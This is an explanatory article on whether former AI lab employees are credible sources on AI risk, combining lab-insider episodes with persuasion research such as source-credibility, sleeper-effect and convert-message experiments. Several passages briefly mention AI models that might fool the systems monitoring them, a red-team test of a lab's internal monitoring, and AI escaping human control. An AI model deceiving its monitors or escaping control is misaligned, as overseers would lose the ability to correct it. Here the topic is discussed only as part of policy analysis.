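# Former AI lab employees as credible sources on AI risk

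## Former lab employees and the meaning of credibility

In the 2020s, people who had left the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence began to warn the public about it. Some posted resignation letters, some testified before the US Congress and some went to newspapers. Reporters introduce them by their old job, which is a large part of why people listen to them. Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker. Researchers usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker will be honest about it). Both are judgements that the audience makes, so a speaker's credibility does not establish whether their claims are true.

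### What a frontier lab is and what its staff can see

In ordinary use, "frontier lab" is a loose term for the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) legally defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

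Lab staff see new models before the public does, because labs use their newest models internally to write code and help with research on the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies disclose information that outsiders mostly have to guess at, including how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones, how long they run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has checked if the models can fool the systems that monitor them.

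Outsiders also have limited knowledge of test results. Companies publish capability results for a model at or soon after its release, but according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether they assess models in the same way when only their own staff use them. Some of the secrecy has a good reason. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) acknowledges that models and the methods for evaluating them are real trade secrets, which forced disclosure could reveal to competitors. California's law requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public records requests.

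Insiders can also describe the decisions a lab makes. In 2024 three people anonymously told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May. Only someone inside the company could know how the testing had felt. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) gives another example, from his three years on OpenAI's technical staff. Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

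What former employees know depends on the access their jobs gave them, and it becomes outdated after they leave. Saunders also told the senators about o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing, but he had left the company in February, seven months earlier. He had seen the security holes himself, but his account of o1 was presumably based on what OpenAI had published, as any outside expert's would be.

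### What "AI risk" covers

The term "AI risk" covers a wide range of harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises these as malicious use (cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable output, possible loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page notes growing evidence of real-world harm.

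The most extreme AI risk is human extinction, usually caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop. California's statute sets a much lower threshold, counting a risk as "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. So two people who are both "worried about AI risk" can be worried about very different things, with different kinds of evidence. A chatbot that gives false medical advice leaves victims and records behind, while the case for extinction has to rest on argument, experiments with present models and somebody's judgement of where AI is heading. Claims about extinction are therefore the hardest for an audience to check, and the ones for which it relies most on the speaker.

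### The people who speak

Five kinds of speaker turn up again and again in public argument about these risks:

- Former employees have worked at a frontier lab and left. Resignation and dismissal both count, so the category takes in Saunders, who resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking.
- Current employees still see the newest models and still depend on the company for their pay. They warn as well. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% within a decade.
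- Executives, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, run the labs. They see whatever they ask to see and have the most to gain or lose from what the public thinks.
- University researchers have published work and academic standing behind them, but generally see only what the labs let out. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are two of the best known.
- Staff of non-profit evaluators test the labs' models and safeguards from outside, with whatever access the labs agree to. That access can be considerable. David Rein of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and, as Charnock and colleagues report, found several new vulnerabilities.

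The same person can fit more than one of these categories. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, had been a professor at the University of Toronto and a Google employee at the same time. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the chief executive of one lab is a former employee of another. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes critical memos about Altman compiled by OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who each went on to found an AI company. Amodei's view of OpenAI is both an insider's testimony and a competitor's opinion, and an audience may weigh it very differently depending on which label the reporter picks.

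The same difficulty arises with the best-known collective statement by lab staff, the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Its thirteen signatories included four anonymous current employees of OpenAI and Neel Nanda, who is listed as "currently Google DeepMind, formerly Anthropic" in the signatory list reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. If the letter persuaded anyone, it would be hard to tell whether former employees, current employees or professors were responsible.

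### Warning and whistleblowing

A resignation warning is a public statement about AI risk that an employee makes on leaving or soon after. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses non-public information about wrongdoing or danger. One person can do both, but many resignation warnings disclose no such information. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, quit in February 2026 with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, dwelt on how much poetry the letter contained.

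Journalists often fail to distinguish whistleblowers from other lab employees who speak publicly about AI risk. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, a "whistleblower" over an interview in which he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. The Right to Warn signatories got the same label, although they were asking for protection for disclosures they might one day want to make. One signatory, Nanda, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either employer. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's charges thin, but pointed to a possible reason in the letter, which said that confidentiality agreements forbade the signatories to say more.

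While arguing against the letter, Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, wrote that lab staff had always been free to worry about AI risk in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. This surely overstates the freedom of departing staff, since OpenAI's standard exit paperwork had until shortly before forbidden them to criticise the company at all. But he was right to distinguish voicing concern from sharing confidential information, because whistleblowing requires such disclosure and a resignation warning does not.

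California's law protects whistleblowing. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover a social media post about the end of humanity.

A whistleblower brings a document, a date or an incident that other people can check, while someone who resigns with a general warning mostly offers their own judgement and the fact that they worked at the lab.

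### Facts and forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024, gave two clear examples in a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald. One was a claim about the past. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased, and Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft never got approval from the "deployment safety board" that the two companies had set up to review models before release. A Microsoft spokesman denied this, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

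Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do anything a human can) would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval was second-hand, and Microsoft denied the testing, but evidence for both parts of the claim emerged almost two years later. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India after a New Yorker investigation in 2026. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the deployment came before the safety board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized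 product launches* (2026).

No investigation can verify the forecasts. The period covered by the 50% forecast for AGI hasn't ended, and when it does, the outcome will provide little evidence of whether 50% was the right number, because either result is compatible with it. The 70% forecast has no deadline, and if the worst version of it comes true, nobody will be alive to assess it.

To judge a former employee's factual claim, the audience needs to know whether the speaker was in a position to find out and is being honest. Honesty does little to show that a forecast is accurate, so its credibility depends more on whether working at a lab makes people better at predicting the future. It might, or it might just surround them with colleagues who share the same expectations.

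Most warnings mix fact and forecast, often within a few sentences. Saunders made a factual claim when he described security holes, and a forecast when he said AGI could plausibly come in as little as three years. His charge that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" depends both on what happened and on a judgment about how much rigour is enough.

Claims about what other insiders think are especially easy to misread. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing advanced AI, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff are generally more worried. This is a factual claim about his colleagues, which he is well placed to make and a good anonymous survey could test. It could be true even if his colleagues are wrong about extinction. Views inside the labs also vary. Seven months earlier, Axios'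 *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without serious damage to society.

### Attention, trust, persuasion and accuracy

When people call former employees "credible", they may have any of four things in mind, and researchers measure each of them differently.

Attention is whether anyone notices. It can be measured by views, headlines and quotations, though a message noticed in one place may go unnoticed in another. During the February 2026 departures, Axios reported that the business and technology worlds were obsessed with the subject but that it "hardly registers" in the White House and Congress. Trust is whether people think the speaker is honest and knows the subject, which surveys measure by asking them. Persuasion is whether the message changes what people believe or want done. Measuring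 it requires a comparison, ideally between people who saw the message and similar people who didn't. Accuracy is whether the claim was true, which can't be established by surveying the audience.

Kokotajlo's India claim shows that a claim can be correct in its central point and still get little attention or trust. In June 2024 it took up a couple of paragraphs in a long article. Platformer treated it as the only specific complaint in a disappointing set, and a large company said it was false. Coxon's resignation post, by contrast, had passed 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), but nobody can yet check whether AI will do what he fears.

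## How people judge experts they cannot check

Few readers of a resignation warning can test its claims, so most judge the person who makes them. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how people do this, usually by showing different groups the same message attributed to different people.

### The same article under two names

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an experiment on students in a Yale history course. The students first rated how much they trusted a long list of people and publications, as part of what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed out booklets of four short articles on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and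 whether television would close cinemas.

Each article came in two versions, one for each side of the question. The name at the bottom was either a source that most students trusted or one that most didn't. For the submarine article, the named sources were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and the Soviet newspaper Pravda. About 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for Pravda.

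The name on an article made almost no difference to what the students learned from it, but a big difference to what they believed. They got 84% of the factual questions right after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one. After subtracting the cases where opinion moved away from the article's position, opinion moved towards it in 23.0% of cases with a trusted name and 6.6% with a distrusted one.

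The results behind this average varied widely. On submarines the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda, while on cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than Fortune magazine. The submarine question is the closest of the four to AI risk, because it concerned what a new technology could do and the students could not check the answer themselves. But only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the results for single topics are uncertain.

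Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Students who had not already shared the conclusion said yes 50% of the time when the source was trusted, nearly the same as the 51% among students who had already shared it but were given a distrusted source. So a reader's existing opinion mattered about as much as the source's credibility.

Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen 7.4, leaving the two at roughly 12% and 14%. The rise is known as the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students forgot the arguments at the same rate whoever had made them, but their urge to reject an argument because it came from Pravda wore off faster. This could happen even to students who could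 still name the source, as more than half could, if they no longer thought of it when the subject came up.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. In 1974, after a series of failures, Gillig and Greenwald asked in the title of their paper whether it was time to lay the effect to rest. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found a stronger effect when the arguments and the reason for distrust had both made a strong first impression, and when people learned of the source only after the message. Hovland and Weiss had named their sources at the end. News reports about AI tend to put the speaker's job near the top, so a distrusted speaker on AI probably gains little persuasiveness over time.

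For former employees, the more important finding is that trusted speakers can lose their advantage over time. If this applies to them, the extra weight a reader gives "a former OpenAI researcher" could be gone in a month. Reminders seem to prevent this. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the trusted speaker's advantage vanished after three weeks among people who were not reminded who had spoken, and grew among people who were. The figures are in Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. A former employee who keeps giving interviews under the same label provides that reminder.

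As Hovland and Weiss pointed out, every article in the Yale experiment was attributed to a named source, so the results can't show how much of the difference in persuasion came from trust in Oppenheimer and how much from distrust of Pravda. The students also had to read the articles, whereas outside a classroom the source's name partly determines whether people read an article.

### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

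In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken described two beliefs that might lead an audience to doubt a speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. Knowledge bias is the belief that the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view of the facts. Reporting bias is the belief that the speaker is unwilling or unable to say what they know.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports an experiment in which people read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could make major changes to its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual ones and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some readers learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests and others that he had worked with industrial ones, which shaped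 what they expected him to know. He spoke either to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, which shaped what readers expected him to be willing to say.

The speech persuaded fewer readers when they had expected it, though the reasons differed. Readers thought the lawyer sincere when his background matched his speech, but they still discounted him because they believed he saw only one side. When the speech matched what the crowd wanted to hear, readers also thought him insincere.

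Harold Kelley's work on how people infer causes explains how they judge claims they cannot check. They ask why the speaker is making the claim, and one possible reason is that it is true. If history or audience would have led the speaker to make the claim even if it were false, people have a second explanation and give less weight to the first. If history and audience would both have discouraged the claim, its truth is the main explanation left.

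Much of the public defence of people who resign with warnings rests on their sincerity, since they gave up money and have nothing to gain. But sincerity only counts against reporting bias, which would mean they are not saying what they believe. They could still have picked up the belief from their colleagues, even if they gave up a fortune for it.

Wood's own follow-up produced less clear results. She gave 288 women students an interview in which a man called Jim H. argued about restricting pornography on campus, after an earlier interview had shown him as strongly for or against unlimited free speech. When he took the side that his earlier views did not predict, the students rated him less biased and more objective, but no more or less sincere. The effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. The predictable speaker is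 described as more persuasive in the results section but less persuasive in the discussion. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about how people perceive bias, but it provides almost no evidence about persuasion.

Wood also mentions earlier studies that did not find the expected effect. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said something predictable lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about.

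### Speaking against one's own interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested a version of the same idea in 1966. They gave people an argument about the powers of the courts, varying which side it took and whether the speaker was a convicted criminal or a respected public official. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for leniency, but when he argued for tougher law enforcement he was very persuasive, about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* uses this result to show that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

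The criminal had low standing and an obvious interest, so he had a lot of credibility to gain. The official was credible arguing either side. If the finding transfers to AI, speaking against interest should most help speakers whom the audience initially trusts least, so it should help an executive more than a professor.

Speakers also seem free of motive when they don't know they have an audience. Macmillan's social psychology textbook describes an experiment by Walster and Festinger in which participants listened to two graduate students talking in the next room. The conversation changed more minds when participants believed the students didn't know anyone was listening. By the same logic, an internal message leaked from a lab might be more convincing than a public letter making the same point, because its writer wasn't trying to persuade the public.

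### When the speaker counts for more than the argument

Two theories from the 1980s describe when people rely on the speaker to judge a message. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a person who is able and motivated to think about a message follows a "central route" and weighs its arguments. A person who lacks the ability or motivation follows a "peripheral route" and uses cues such as the speaker's status. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which is close attention to the arguments, from heuristic processing, which uses rules of thumb such as "experts are usually right". In this model, people put in only as much effort as they need to feel confident in a judgement.

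Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman ran the classic test in 1981. Students heard a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation, which they were told might start either the next year or in ten years. The arguments were strong or weak, and the proposal came from a national education commission or a high school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source. Chaiken (1980) found a similar split using a speaker's likability. Readers with a stake in the topic were more persuaded when there were more arguments, whether or not they liked the speaker.

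Cues and arguments are hard to separate fully. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004) argue that the students in the 1981 study may have used good arguments as a sign that the source was expert. In their own experiment, better arguments worked partly by making the source seem more expert, and this effect tended to be stronger among people who rated their own expertise as low. People can also treat a message's length as a sign of its quality. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) found that people who could recall little about a topic were more persuaded by long messages than by short ones. A reader who feels they have weighed a former employee's reasoning may only have noticed that it was long and sounded technical.

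AI risk fits the conditions for relying on cues quite well. It is technical, so most readers cannot check an argument about, say, whether a safety test can detect a model that is hiding its aims. It is also unfamiliar. Many people who use chatbots every day have no settled view on whether a more advanced system could escape human control. Kumkale and colleagues draw the same distinction with phones, noting that someone can know a lot about phones in general and have no opinion on a new brand.

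The effect of fear is harder to predict. A threat to everyone's life should make people want to think hard, which on both theories should give the arguments more weight, but motivation doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to evaluate them. Reimer and colleagues cite research in which laypeople often relied on a source's expertise when judging risks. Extinction is also more remote from daily choices than next year's exam was. Readers will probably be worried and motivated to think, but still have to decide whom to believe.

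A textbook chapter from Guilford Press (2016) reviews experiments in which live and video messages drew more attention to the speaker than written ones did. This helped speakers the audience trusted and hurt those it distrusted. An interview with a former employee should therefore be more persuasive on film than in writing to people who trust the employee, and less persuasive to people who don't.

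### How large the effects are

The most quoted estimate of how much a source affects persuasion is from Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*. They found that changing the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and that expertise had the largest effect, at 16%. The 9% average covers only studies that reported significant findings, so it overestimates the usual effect.

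Kumkale and colleagues give lower figures. They combined 53 data sets, with about 4,500 people, from studies that measured opinions at least twice. They measured *d*, the difference in opinion between the trusted-source and distrusted-source groups divided by the spread of opinions within the groups. It was 0.35 to 0.42 right after the message, depending on the statistical model, and 0.21 to 0.23 at the later measurement, an average of about two weeks after the first.

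A *d* of 0.42 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the trusted source would be more persuaded about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. A *d* of 0.23 means about 56%. On the usual conversion, a *d* of 0.35 to 0.42 corresponds to 3% or 4% of the variation, less than half of Wilson and Sherrell's figure.

The effect depended heavily on the audience. Among people with no prior opinion and little deep knowledge of the subject, *d* was 0.75, roughly double the average, and then fell to 0.35. Among people who already had an opinion, it was 0.33 for the less knowledgeable and 0.24 for the more knowledgeable, a difference that could be due to chance. So the central claim of both theories, that people rely on the speaker when they can't evaluate the argument themselves, held up only for people who had not yet made up their minds.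 People who have already decided that AI doom is hype, or that it is obvious, can judge a warning by that opinion more quickly than by looking up who wrote it.

Results vary a lot between studies. The largest data set in the collection, from a 2004 study of 270 people by Jones and colleagues, shows no effect (*d* of −0.05). Evidence in the message doesn't reliably cancel the effect of the source. In McCroskey's 1966 experiments, adding evidence eliminated the source's advantage in one comparison, reduced it slightly in two and increased it in a fourth.

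A bigger problem in applying these findings to former employees is that the experiments compare extremes such as Oppenheimer and Pravda. Kumkale and colleagues also left out studies whose participants did not see one source as more credible than the other. Most people find both a former OpenAI engineer and a computer science professor credible, so the gap between them should be much smaller than 0.4, and a survey experiment would need a large sample to detect it.

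### Predictions for four kinds of speaker

The table applies these ideas to the main speakers on AI risk. **Its entries are predictions from the theory, not findings.** They describe what an ordinary audience would expect of each speaker before the speaker says anything.

| Speaker | Perceived expertise | Expected knowledge bias | Expected reporting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | High on the science, lower on what labs are doing | Low to moderate: sees mostly what labs publish | Low, unless a lab pays for the research |
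| Executive | High on the company, mixed on the science | High: has staked a career on the technology | High: has a product to sell |
| Current employee | High | Moderate to high: shares colleagues' assumptions | High: depends on the lab for pay |
| Former employee | High, but dated as time passes | Moderate to high: learned from the same colleagues | Low to moderate: no salary at stake, but perhaps a grievance, shares or a restrictive contract |

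An expected bias makes a message less credible only if the bias would have produced that message. Audiences expect current employees to protect their employer, so that bias cannot explain a warning that one of them gives under their own name, as Evan Hubinger did at Anthropic. A former employee has less to lose by warning, and some readers will assume that people who leave a company tend to criticise it. On this theory, the current employee's warning should be more persuasive, though the attention paid to resignations might suggest the opposite. A former employee who left on bad terms and then called the lab careful should also be unusually convincing.

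The job that someone held should matter as well. Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards team at Anthropic, and a reader could suppose that people take such jobs because they are already worried. An engineer who had spent years making models more powerful would be harder to explain away. (Whether a change of mind adds anything beyond this surprise is a separate question, and researchers have tested it directly.)

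Academics do rather well in the table. Their main weakness is a lack of access, which hurts their credibility only on questions about what is happening inside a lab. An audience has little reason to consider a professor less credible than a former employee on whether advanced AI could be dangerous in principle.

Executives' warnings about their own products are the hardest to judge. A chief executive who says the technology could kill people invites regulation and may scare off customers, so the warning seems to go against the executive's interest, which makes it look more credible. But saying that a product might end the world also suggests that it is very powerful, and some people hear the warning as advertising.

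*Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* (Bhui and Gershman, 2020) studied a milder example, the car rental firm Avis's slogan "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". Coming second is normally a bad sign, but not if customers think the leader bought its popularity with advertising, because the leader's size is then weak evidence of its quality. The study gave about 1,700 people a story about two rental firms and the same message based on the slogan. The message's effect depended on what people believed about the market. When the story stated that both firms advertised about equally, the share who became more likely to choose the second firm was 10 percentage points lower than when the richer firm could advertise more.

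An executive's warning should work in a similar way. People who think fear is bad for business will see the warning as a costly admission and give it extra credit. People who think fear attracts investors will expect an executive to say such things, and will discount the warning for both knowledge bias and reporting bias. A poll that averaged the two groups could find a moderate level of trust that hardly anyone holds. The executive could address this by giving up revenue to back the warning, for instance by delaying a profitable product, since that is harder to explain as marketing.

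## Do people who change sides persuade more?

Campaigners have long valued converts as advocates. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign ran an advertisement, "Confessions of a Republican", in which an actor explained why he was deserting his party. The group Voices for Vaccines collects stories from people who used to oppose vaccination. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples. Someone who resigns from an AI lab and warns about the technology they helped to build looks like the same kind of convert.

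In a conversion message, the speaker says they used to hold the opposite view and explains why they changed. This might persuade people by making the speaker look honest. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing and can lose the speaker friends or income, so it could work as a costly signal, meaning an act that is informative because someone insincere would be unwilling to bear the consequences. It might also make the case look stronger, since a convert has to say what was wrong with the old view. Former employees who leave without explaining much would still become somewhat more persuasive if the effect comes from looking honest, but would gain very little if it comes from the reasons given.

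### The Mark Lynas experiment

Lyons and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using a speech that Mark Lynas gave to the 2013 Oxford Farming Conference. Lynas, an environmental writer, had helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops, but in the speech he came out in favour of them. In spring 2017, the researchers randomly assigned 727 US adults to watch one of three clips from it.

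In the first clip, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas argued that GM crops need less insecticide, that they have brought billions of dollars in benefits to farmers in developing countries, that farmers in India and Brazil wanted them enough to pirate them, and that the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second clip, which lasted 83 seconds, he made the same arguments but also said he used to believe that GM crops increased the use of chemicals, helped only big companies, were unwanted in poor countries and were dangerous. The third clip, which lasted three and a quarter minutes, repeated everything in the second and added an account of how he changed his mind. He had realised that rejecting the science on GM crops was inconsistent with defending it on climate change, so he read more of the research.

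Viewers then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. Lyons and colleagues combined the answers into one attitude scale. Viewers also rated Lynas's credibility (including his sincerity, honesty and expertise) and the strength of each of his four arguments. The table compares the two conversion videos with the plain advocacy video. Its last row is calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

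| Difference from the advocacy video | 83-second conversion video | Longer conversion video |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of Lynas (1 to 7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Strength of his arguments (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Attitude to GM food, through argument strength | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Attitude to GM food, in total | +0.08 | +0.13 |

Both differences in argument strength were statistically significant, but neither difference in credibility was. A randomly chosen viewer of a conversion video would rate the arguments as stronger than a randomly chosen viewer of the advocacy video would about 58% of the time. The conversion videos also made no significant difference to whether viewers thought Lynas had gathered new information, how thoughtful they found him, or whether they thought other people had manipulated him. These results explain the paper's subtitle, "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals".

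The effect on attitudes was small. The attitude scale had a standard deviation of 0.75, so the gain of 0.15 through argument strength is a fifth of a standard deviation. The total effects are lower because the regression also contains a small negative effect that doesn't run through the arguments. The paper reports significance tests for the separate paths but not for the totals, and with about 200 people per video in the analysis, neither total is clearly distinguishable from zero.

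The evidence that argument strength explains the effect is also weaker than it looks. Viewers rated the arguments after giving their attitudes, and some of the questions overlapped. For example, they rated whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to rating their own confidence in GM crops. Someone who already liked GM crops would tend to score high on both, so it is hard to tell which judgement came first.

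The credibility result doesn't have this problem, because it compares randomly assigned groups. But the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Of the people who saw the advocacy video, 54% thought that Lynas had changed his mind, compared with 92% and 91% for the conversion videos. The advocacy viewers may have got the idea from the title card, which named two of his books on climate change. If viewers find converts more credible, over half of the comparison group may already have been rating Lynas higher for that reason. And since Lynas was the speaker in all three videos, the experiment can show whether it helps a convert to talk about the conversion, but not whether a convert is more persuasive than someone who supported GM crops all along.

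A speaker may not need to be a convert to get this benefit. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the message worked better because it was two-sided, presenting old beliefs and then refuting them. Earlier research had found that messages that raise objections and answer them persuade better than one-sided ones. A professor can do this too, by writing "many people think the danger is exaggerated, and here is why I disagree". No group in the experiment saw a lifelong supporter of GM crops make a two-sided argument, so the story of changing sides may have added nothing.

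### Converts compared with lifelong believers

Older experiments compared converts with other speakers, and the converts did better. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, attributed a message against alcohol to either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. Participants rated the former alcoholic more favourably and found the message more persuasive, even when the wording was identical. Ratings were higher still when the former alcoholic spoke in the first person, and when their past drinking had been extreme rather than similar to the participant's own.

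These are ratings of a message, though, and people can rate a message as persuasive without being persuaded. A former alcoholic also knows what heavy drinking is like, so the advantage could come mostly from experience rather than conversion. The two are also hard to separate in former lab employees, who have inside experience whether or not they have changed their minds.

In the experiment that most resembles a resignation, Dutton (1973) tested what he called the "maverick effect" using speakers who had abandoned a career. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, people trusted these speakers more than ones who gave their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. This is the best support for the idea that leaving is persuasive in itself, but the comparison is a weak one because everyone expects an official spokesperson to say what the employer wants. The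 result suggests that a former OpenAI researcher would be more persuasive than OpenAI's press office, but we can learn little from it about how the researcher would compare with a professor.

Reich and Tormala (2013), whose attribution questions Lyons and colleagues adapted, suggest why changing sides might help in one case and hurt in another. When a speaker contradicts their own earlier opinion, the audience looks for an explanation. If the new arguments are strong, people conclude that the speaker has thought harder or learned something, and the change makes the message more persuasive. If the arguments are weak, people explain the change less favorably, and the advantage shrinks or reverses. The advantage also appeared only when people already trusted the speaker a lot.

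Credibility did matter in *Facing the Strain* (2023), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines led by Jeff Conlin. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations*, participants saw one of three conversion messages or one of three one-sided messages in favour of vaccination. Using several messages improves on the Lynas experiment, where the results could depend on one man's speech. Among vaccine-hesitant people, the conversion messages improved attitudes to the vaccine and raised the intention to get it. The source's credibility explained the effect on attitudes among the most hesitant, while counterarguing, or how much people silently object to what they hear, explained it among the less hesitant.

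In a follow-up, *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues recruited US adults who were still unvaccinated. Conversion messages again improved their attitudes, but didn't directly reduce their resistance to getting the vaccine. This time the effect was explained by homophily, the feeling that the speaker is similar to oneself, and the researchers found no support for argument strength as the explanation. Conlin still told Medical Xpress (2024) that the reasons for converting need to be convincing and well told.

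These results may differ because a convert's identity matters most to people who still hold the convert's old view. Someone refusing a vaccine hears from a person who had the same doubts, whereas most viewers in the Lynas experiment had no strong doubts about GM. Only 19% rated it as a very or extremely important issue, and 8% said they knew a lot about it. This explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in many other ways. It is also somewhat weakened by a test in which Lyons and colleagues found no reliable difference in how committed environmentalists, Lynas's own side, responded.

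### Politicians who break with their party

A politician can also surprise people by contradicting their own party, without claiming to have changed their mind. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested this on the false rumour that President Obama's health care reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. In an August 2009 Pew Research Center poll, 30% of Americans said the rumour was true and another 20% weren't sure.

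According to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, in May 2010 Berinsky randomly assigned 1,701 people to receive either no correction of a rumour or corrections from different sources. The most effective source was a Republican member of Congress, according to a New York Times article quoted by MIT News. Berinsky had expected this from an earlier theoretical model by Calvert, in which a biased adviser is especially informative when they go against their bias.

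Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, found the same pattern in a survey experiment on global warming. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most likely to persuade people to accept the scientific consensus, though the size of the effect depended on the listener's party. These Republicans were more persuasive than scientists, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. In an article for a general audience, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) suggested that they persuade people because their position is rare for a Republican and potentially risky for their careers. Representative Bob Inglis, for example, lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

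Not every such experiment has worked. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections on COVID-19, climate change and vaccines, and found that both kinds of messaging had only limited effects.

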